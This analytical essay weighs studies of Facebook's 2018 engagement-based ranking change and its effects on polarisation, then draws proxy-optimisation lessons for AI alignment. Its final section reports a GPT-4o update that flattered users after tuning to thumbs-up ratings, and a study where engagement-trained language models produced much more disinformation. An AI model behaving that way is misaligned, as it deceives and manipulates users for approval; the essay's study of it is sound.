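The behaviour of Poland's two main parties fits less well with the claim that the 2018 change made parties more negative. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Neither resembles the unnamed party that went from 50% to 80% negative, though Morris couldn't establish which party that was. Sotrender's founder, Dominik Batorski, also warned that much of the fighting happened away from the official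 pages. Law and Justice's attacks on LGBT "ideology", for instance, did not appear on its main account. A party could therefore keep its own page pleasant and leave the attacks to others. Facebook objected, correctly, that shares and comments don't show how many people saw a post, but it kept the data on reach private.

In 12 European countries, including Poland and Spain, parties' Facebook posts became more negative between the European Parliament elections of 2014 and 2019. The 2019 posts contained more attacks on opponents and more negative emotion, and posts of this kind drew more engagement than others. Campaigning as a whole may not have become more negative. Holtz-Bacha and Johansson (2022), in *Attacking Each Other, Attacking Europe*, classed only 14% of all campaign messages in 2019 as negative, less than in 2014. If both findings hold, something about Facebook may have encouraged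 attacks, although different definitions of negativity could also explain the difference. Because nothing was measured between 2014 and 2019, nobody can date the increase to January 2018. The migrant crisis of 2015 and the growth of far-right parties also occurred in those five years.

### Local parties in the United States

American Republicans initially thought that the new ranking was aimed at them. In June 2018 party leaders and Brad Parscale, who had run Trump's digital campaign in 2016, met Facebook executives to complain, and Parscale later called "healthy" a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative video. Later data point the other way. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, collected the posts of more than a thousand local party organisations and used a changepoint model, a statistical method for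 finding the date at which a series shifts, to see when the two parties' engagement diverged. The model put the shift near the end of 2018. In an interview with Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, the researchers gave the totals:

| Shares of local parties' posts | Democratic | Republican | Republican shares per Democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
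| January to June 2018 | 222,297 | 150,862 | 0.68 |
| January to June 2019 | 800,659 | 1,684,586 | 2.10 |

Republican posts went from getting fewer shares than Democratic posts to getting twice as many, a threefold gain relative to the Democrats, even though Democratic parties posted more often. Democratic shares also rose to 3.6 times their earlier level, in a year without a national election, so the Republican gain was not simply a transfer of shares from one party to the other.

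The study's best feature is its comparison with Twitter, where the same kind of local organisations saw no such jump, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). Meta called the inference "implausible", pointing out that MSI reduced public content such as party posts, and attributed the trend to a divisive election cycle. Twitter users lived through the same elections, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the two sites have different users.

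Timing is a bigger problem, because Democratic posts were still ahead in the first half of 2018, when MSI was already in force. If MSI was responsible, either the parties and their followers took months to adapt or Facebook made a further adjustment in the autumn. Reuning said nobody could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. The study also counts interactions without measuring tone, so it can't show that angrier posts gave Republicans their advantage.

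### Partisan readers and low-quality news

Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, had access to something closer to Facebook's own records. Facebook gives approved researchers monthly counts of views, clicks, comments and other responses for widely shared links, broken down by users' estimated politics, with random noise added to protect privacy. They took 1,231 popular news sites with existing scores for ideology and quality, and followed American users' engagement with them from January 2017 to December 2020. To measure how far apart liberals and conservatives were in their reading, they calculated

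$$\text{gap} = |\mu_C - \mu_L|, \qquad \mu_G = \frac{\sum_u i(u)\, n_G(u)}{\sum_u n_G(u)}$$

where $i(u)$ is the ideology score of the site behind link $u$, from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and $n_G(u)$ is the number of clicks on it from group $G$, with $C$ for conservatives and $L$ for liberals. A wider gap means that the two groups are clicking on more different sites.

Engagement fell through 2017, then rose from about the start of 2018 until early 2020. Around the time it began to rise, the gap widened moderately and a larger share of clicks went to low-quality sites. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest a mechanism. Strongly partisan users comment and react angrily more often per news post they see than moderates do, so a ranking that rewards comments would give extra reach to what partisans read, which on the conservative side includes more low-quality sites. That extra reach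 would then bring in more comments.

The rest of the series gives this loop little support, though it is plausible. The gap widened only briefly in 2018. For most of the two years in which engagement was climbing, the gap narrowed and the average quality of what people clicked on improved. If MSI had been steadily pushing people towards extreme and unreliable sites, the effect should have appeared in that period. In early 2020, at about the time Facebook reduced the weight of reshares, engagement fell while the gap widened sharply and the low-quality share returned to about 30%. Fraxanet and colleagues note that moderates and partisans differ less in how often they share than in how often they comment, so cutting the weight of reshares may have given partisans' comments relatively more influence. But the pandemic began in the same months, and they don't claim to have separated its effects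 from those of the reshare change.

They also warn that a small number of very active users could account for these totals. Links to all other sites had similar turning points, so the 2018 recovery was not limited to news.

### Whether feeds became more political

The largest estimated effect comes from Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*. They recruited 1,115 Americans who shared lists of the pages and groups they followed, and collected 193 million posts published between 2012 and July 2023 from a random tenth of those pages and groups. A language model labelled each English or Spanish post as political or not. To estimate the effect of MSI, they fitted a statistical model to the period before January 2018, projected it forward, and compared the projection with what happened.

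The political share of posts was 15.5% above the projection in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth. These are relative figures. If 18% of posts would otherwise have been political, roughly the average Zaman and colleagues report, a 15.5% increase raises the share to about 21%. The number of political posts differed from the projection by less than 1%, so nearly all of the increase must come from a fall in non-political posts, of about a sixth if the starting share was 18%. Zaman and colleagues conclude that MSI filtered unengaging, non-political material out of people's feeds, while political posts remained because they start discussions.

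However, they counted the posts that pages published, regardless of where Facebook ranked them in people's feeds. A ranking change can affect that count only indirectly, by changing what pages do. A gardening page that loses most of its audience may post less or stop, while a political page whose followers argue under every post has good reason to continue. Some of the European news outlets did post less after the announcement, so this is plausible. If it happened widely, it would be a real effect of MSI that Facebook's tests on samples of users would have missed. But hobby pages could have posted less or stopped for many other reasons over four years. The participants also listed the pages they followed when they joined the study, which may differ considerably from those they followed in 2018.

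Zaman and colleagues used the same method to study Facebook's later retreat from politics. From early 2021 on, they found about half a percent fewer political posts than projected and no significant change in the political share of posts. Yet over much the same period, Talaga and colleagues measured the 78% fall in reactions to news posts. Pages evidently kept publishing political posts, but far fewer people responded to them and probably far fewer saw them. Because the number of published posts barely changed when the ranking did, it is a poor guide to how much politics people saw in their feeds after 2018.

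## Controlled experiments, theory and the lesson for AI alignment

The complaint that Facebook's 2018 change rewarded outrage contains three claims: ranking by engagement moves divisive posts up people's feeds, people write more such posts because they do well, and citizens end up more hostile to each other. Each claim can be true without the next. Ranking could promote divisive posts before publishers responded by writing more of them, and people could read a lot of angry material without disliking each other more. Experiments have tested the first claim fairly well and the third with mixed results, but the usual kind of experiment can't test the second.

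### Facebook's denial

Facebook mostly responded to the claim about divisions in society. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In a longer version of the statement, published in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company repeated that contact with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative.

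Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an October 2021 memo to staff, added that polarisation had fallen in several countries where many people use social media, and that divisive posts and falsehoods also circulate on iMessage and WhatsApp, which don't rank messages. These are good arguments against the view that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but the 2018 change could still have worsened divisions that began for other reasons. The memo also concedes part of the claim about selection, saying that everyone has a "rogue uncle" with extreme views and that the change made people more likely to come across his posts.

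Days later Zuckerberg argued in a public post that it would be illogical for Facebook to push angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads next to it. That is a reason to doubt that Facebook wanted anger, but a company can dislike a side effect and still keep the ranking that produces it if it also keeps people commenting.

### The 2020 election experiments

Meta's researchers and outside academics ran the largest randomised experiments on Facebook's feed around the 2020 US election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who observed the project as its rapporteur, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence.

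In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed every reshared post from some users' feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, clicked on fewer partisan stories, and knew less about the news. Their political attitudes, including their hostility to the other party, did not measurably change.

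A second experiment gave users a feed in time order instead of the ranked one. They spent much less time on Facebook and saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Again the researchers found no significant difference in polarisation. In a third experiment, they cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and none of eight measures of attitudes changed.

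These results are evidence against a large, quick effect on attitudes, but three months during an election campaign may be a bad time to look for one. Links to political news also made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook, according to Iyer, so even a drastic change to the feed alters a small part of anyone's political reading.

None of the experiments tested the 2018 change itself. By the autumn of 2020, Facebook had reduced the weight of predicted reshares for political and health posts and was removing the points for angry reactions. The comparison group therefore had a milder version of MSI than the one BuzzFeed complained about.

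Facebook also changed its ranking while the study was running. It had prepared "break glass" measures for the election, such as limiting live videos that its software predicted were about the vote, and it told staff that it kept some of them until February 2021. Fraxanet and colleagues cite these measures as an example of how changes a platform doesn't fully disclose can affect even a well-designed study. In September 2024 the journal Science published a letter criticising the time-order experiment on these grounds, along with an editorial by Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. The editorial said the emergency measures might have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

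The comparison between the two groups remains fair despite the criticism, because Facebook assigned users to them at random and the experiment covered the same months for both. But the ranked feed may not have been typical. If the emergency measures removed many false and inflammatory posts from it, the experiment understates how much a normal ranked feed differs from a time-ordered one in incivility. The finding that ranking reduced content from untrustworthy sources might not hold in an ordinary month.

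### Evidence from Twitter and X

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the claim about selection more directly. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The tweets picked by the ranking expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and were more hostile to the other political side.

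Users slightly preferred the tweets the ranking selected overall, but they valued its political tweets less than those in the time-ordered list. That is consistent with people replying to political posts they would rather not have seen. This was an audit of two lists rather than a randomised trial. Twitter's formula also differed from Facebook's, though both ranked posts by predicted responses.

Milli and colleagues simulated the obvious remedy, which is to rank by what users say they want. Anger and hostility fell, but mostly because users saw fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

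Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did find an effect on attitudes. They built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter), using a language model to spot posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For a week in the summer of 2024, some of the 1,256 participants saw about 91% fewer of these posts than their comparison group, and others saw 23% more. On a 100-point scale of warmth towards the other party, the first group became about 2.1 points warmer and the second about 2.5 points cooler. Both estimates are only just statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues equate them to roughly three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. However, they measured attitudes only the day after the experiment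 and don't know whether the change lasted.

This experiment probably worked where the Facebook experiments didn't because it changed only the relevant posts. A time-ordered Facebook feed removes some uncivil posts, but it also adds some unreliable ones and reorders many unrelated ones. This experiment also had more relevant posts to change. Political and social posts made up 32% of what its users saw, and a third of those were hostile enough to count.

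In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts. But in an exploratory analysis, they found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. This complicates the claim about selection, because it suggests that an engagement ranking could spread hostility mainly by spreading political posts.

### What these experiments can't measure

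Suppose that $Y(r,R)$ is how much divisive material a user sees when the user's own feed has ranking $r$ and everybody else's has ranking $R$, with 0 for the old ranking and 1 for the new. The full effect of switching everyone over is

$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,0) = [\,Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)\,] + [\,Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)\,]$$

The first bracket is the effect of a user's own ranking, which is all that an experiment on individual users measures. The second bracket is the effect on a user whose own ranking stays the same while everyone else's changes. It includes how publishers and parties respond once the ranking favors angry posts. Facebook's own tests on samples of users could not detect those responses either.

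Running the same experiment for longer wouldn't solve this, because a Polish party has no reason to write differently for the few followers who are in a test. Facebook would have had to change the ranking for whole countries and compare them with others. Milli and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their audit of Twitter. The time-ordered list also contains tweets by people who have learned what the ranking rewards, so the comparison may understate the ranking's long-run effect.

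### A model of the feedback loop

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) offers a theory of how a score like MSI could promote extreme material, and tests it on the 2018 change. In the model, people look for news about an unknown fact, such as the benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a private hint about the truth, and both the hints and the news items cluster around the truth. A click on an item adds 1 to its popularity, and a "highlight", such as a like or a share, adds a further $\eta$. More popular items appear higher up, where more people click on them.

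People highlight only items close to their own view, and those with unusual views do so more often. In the simplest version, the probability that a person is the sort who highlights at all is

$$p(x) = 1 - e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-\theta}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

where $x$ is the person's view, $\theta$ the truth and $\sigma$ the spread of views. This is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% for someone one standard deviation out and 86% for someone two out. The clicks that an item at position $y$ eventually gets are then roughly proportional to

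$$(1+\eta\,\mu(y))\,f(y)$$

where $f(y)$ is how common such items are and $\mu(y)$ is how many highlights they attract. With $\eta=0$, clicks simply follow the supply of news and peak at the truth. As $\eta$ grows, items on either side of the middle gain, because that is where the people who highlight are. Engagement rises, and so do polarisation and the average distance between what people read and the truth.

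The result depends heavily on who does the highlighting. If moderates are as likely to highlight as everyone else, the result reverses, and a larger $\eta$ pulls clicks towards the truth while still raising engagement. Germano and colleagues think this case describes film recommendations or restaurant reviews. They think the harmful case describes political news, for which they cite evidence that people with strong views share the most. In the model, the advertisers' dislike of extreme content that Zuckerberg cited would reduce the $\eta$ a platform chooses, but a platform that cares about engagement would still choose a higher value than the least harmful one.

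The model leaves out much of how MSI worked. In the model, the stock of news is fixed, so nobody learns to write angrier posts. People also highlight only what they agree with, whereas MSI rewarded comments most, including furious ones from people who disagreed. The model therefore explains how a ranking could favour the extremes, but it explains little about outrage.

Germano and colleagues ran the test on 26,558 interviews from Italian opinion polls between June 2017 and June 2018. They compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, before and after the change. The share of internet users who placed themselves outside the political centre rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to the others, from an overall base of 36%. Hostility between supporters of different parties rose by about 0.12 standard deviations (0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation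 of 0.57). The figure in the paper's text is 0.9, which doesn't fit its own estimates. In American surveys, the share of Facebook users calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by about 7 points relative to users of other social media, from an overall base of 19%.

Unlike the 2020 experiments, this method can pick up the effects of publishers' adaptation, but it can also pick up many other influences. The Italian polls have questions about the internet but none about Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018 in which the Five Star Movement, a party that developed online, came first. The results hold when the months up to March are left out, but this doesn't remove the election's aftermath, which began at about the time the effect on extremism first became significant, in the third month after the update. No national election fell between the American surveys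 on either side of the update, in August 2017 and May 2018. But there were only six survey waves, spread over more than three years that also included the 2016 presidential election and the 2018 midterms. I think the study is modest evidence that MSI increased polarisation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### The proxy argument

The case appeals to people who work on AI alignment because it seems to show a proxy objective going wrong at full scale. The argument runs in four steps:

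1. Facebook's stated aim was closeness between people, and through it their well-being.
2. The score counted interactions, with no regard to what people said in them.
3. The ranking promoted posts with high predicted scores, and publishers and parties began writing posts to match.
4. The score and the aim separated. Comments and daily use held up better in tests, while many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse.

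Internal documents establish the second step and the first half of the third. The evidence for the rest of the third step is mostly what publishers and political parties said about themselves. The fourth step has less support than alignment writers tend to assume, because nobody outside Facebook knows how satisfied users would have been in 2018 under the old ranking.

Goodhart's law is the general name for this: a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separate several ways in which it happens. The mildest, which they call regressional, needs only an imprecise measure. If a post's score $S$ is its real value $V$ plus unrelated error $E$, both normally distributed around zero, then

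$$E[V \mid S=s] = s\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

When value and error vary equally, a post that scores 10 points above average is worth only 5 points above average. The post is still better than average, so an imprecise score of this sort can't explain a feed that gets worse.

Something else has to go wrong for that to happen. The measure's error may be related to the value it is meant to track, as when a quarrel adds comments but damages friendships. The relationship between measure and value may also break down at the extremes, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure; the handful of posts with a billion points are a plausible example. Or the measure may track the target without causing it. People who exchange more messages may be less lonely, but drawing them into a comment thread with their cousin's colleagues may not help. MSI had all these weaknesses at launch,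 before anyone had tried to exploit it.

Adversarial failure, by contrast, requires other people with aims of their own. A party that turns to attacks because they spread further is responding to what it has learned the score rewards. Lars Backstrom, who ran Facebook's ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that any optimisation "gets exploited or taken advantage of" and that the integrity team was there to deal with it. His description fits the parties but not the quarrel among friends, which nobody engineered. Facebook could have discovered that its measure was loose by asking users about the posts it promoted, but parties could still learn to exploit a better measure.

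Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020), written before the leak, presents the change as an example of a large company altering its system for the sake of well-being, rather than as a warning. Stray recommends that companies involve the affected community, choose a metric with them, and keep checking the outcome. Facebook met that standard only in part. It asked users what feedback they valued, but it gave its analysts about a month to set the weights and kept MSI as a goal after users complained.

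The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI systems, lists the case as Incident 164, in which the News Feed "allegedly" boosted misinformation after adopting MSI. The entry is based only on Hagey and Horwitz's article, so it adds no further evidence of what happened.

### Four objections to the lesson

Engagement was one of Facebook's own goals, and Hagey and Horwitz report that people inside the company saw it as an important sign of the health of the business. One could therefore argue that MSI did what Facebook wanted, and that the well-being it failed to deliver was never the real target. This is a strong objection to accounts in which well-meaning engineers lose control of their software. The proxy problem remains, however, because Facebook wanted engagement as a means to lasting use, and by early 2019 its own ranking team had concluded that pursuing MSI no longer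 increased visits.

Managers also knew about the problem. Facebook's staff had noticed it and proposed corrections, and Zuckerberg declined to extend one of them if it would lower MSI by much. That makes this largely a case of corporate decision-making, whereas alignment researchers worry most about systems whose faults nobody notices or can correct. Still, Zuckerberg's condition shows how a proxy can become entrenched, because managers were using MSI to judge a proposal based on the view that MSI was a poor guide.

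A third difficulty is that Facebook ranked posts by likes, comments and shares well before 2018. The change replaced one set of proxies with another, so comparing the years before and after can show at most the effect of giving more weight to comments and reshares, not the effect of optimising a proxy. Evidence for the broader lesson has to come from comparisons with feeds that aren't ranked by engagement, such as the audit of Twitter, which also provides better evidence on selection.

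Cutting the weight of anger to zero reduced misinformation without reducing activity. So engagement and quality didn't conflict in that case, and Facebook had set a weight badly. But angry reactions supplied a tiny share of all points, and larger changes did reduce engagement. In the 2020 experiment without reshares, clicks and reactions fell, and Iyer's figures imply that people spent about 5% less time on Facebook. That is a fairly small loss, though it is the kind that Zuckerberg had said he wouldn't accept.

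### Language models tuned to approval

The closest recent parallel is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse whatever they said. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a follow-up in May, it added that it had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. The update had looked good in tests on a sample of users, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

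Like Facebook with MSI, OpenAI used a response that was easy to count as a stand-in for a benefit it couldn't measure, and its product tests didn't catch the problem. But a thumbs-up at least means the user liked the answer, whereas under MSI a furious comment earned the same 30 points as a kind one. OpenAI also reversed its change in days, while Facebook took more than two years to stop rewarding angry reactions.

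Batu El and James Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) comes closer to the experience of the Polish parties. El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stick to the facts. The training changed the models' writing directly, whereas Facebook's ranking could only choose among posts that people had already written, and publishers and parties took months to adapt to it. The simulated audiences were also language models, playing the part of voters and readers, so the experiment does not show how real people would have responded.
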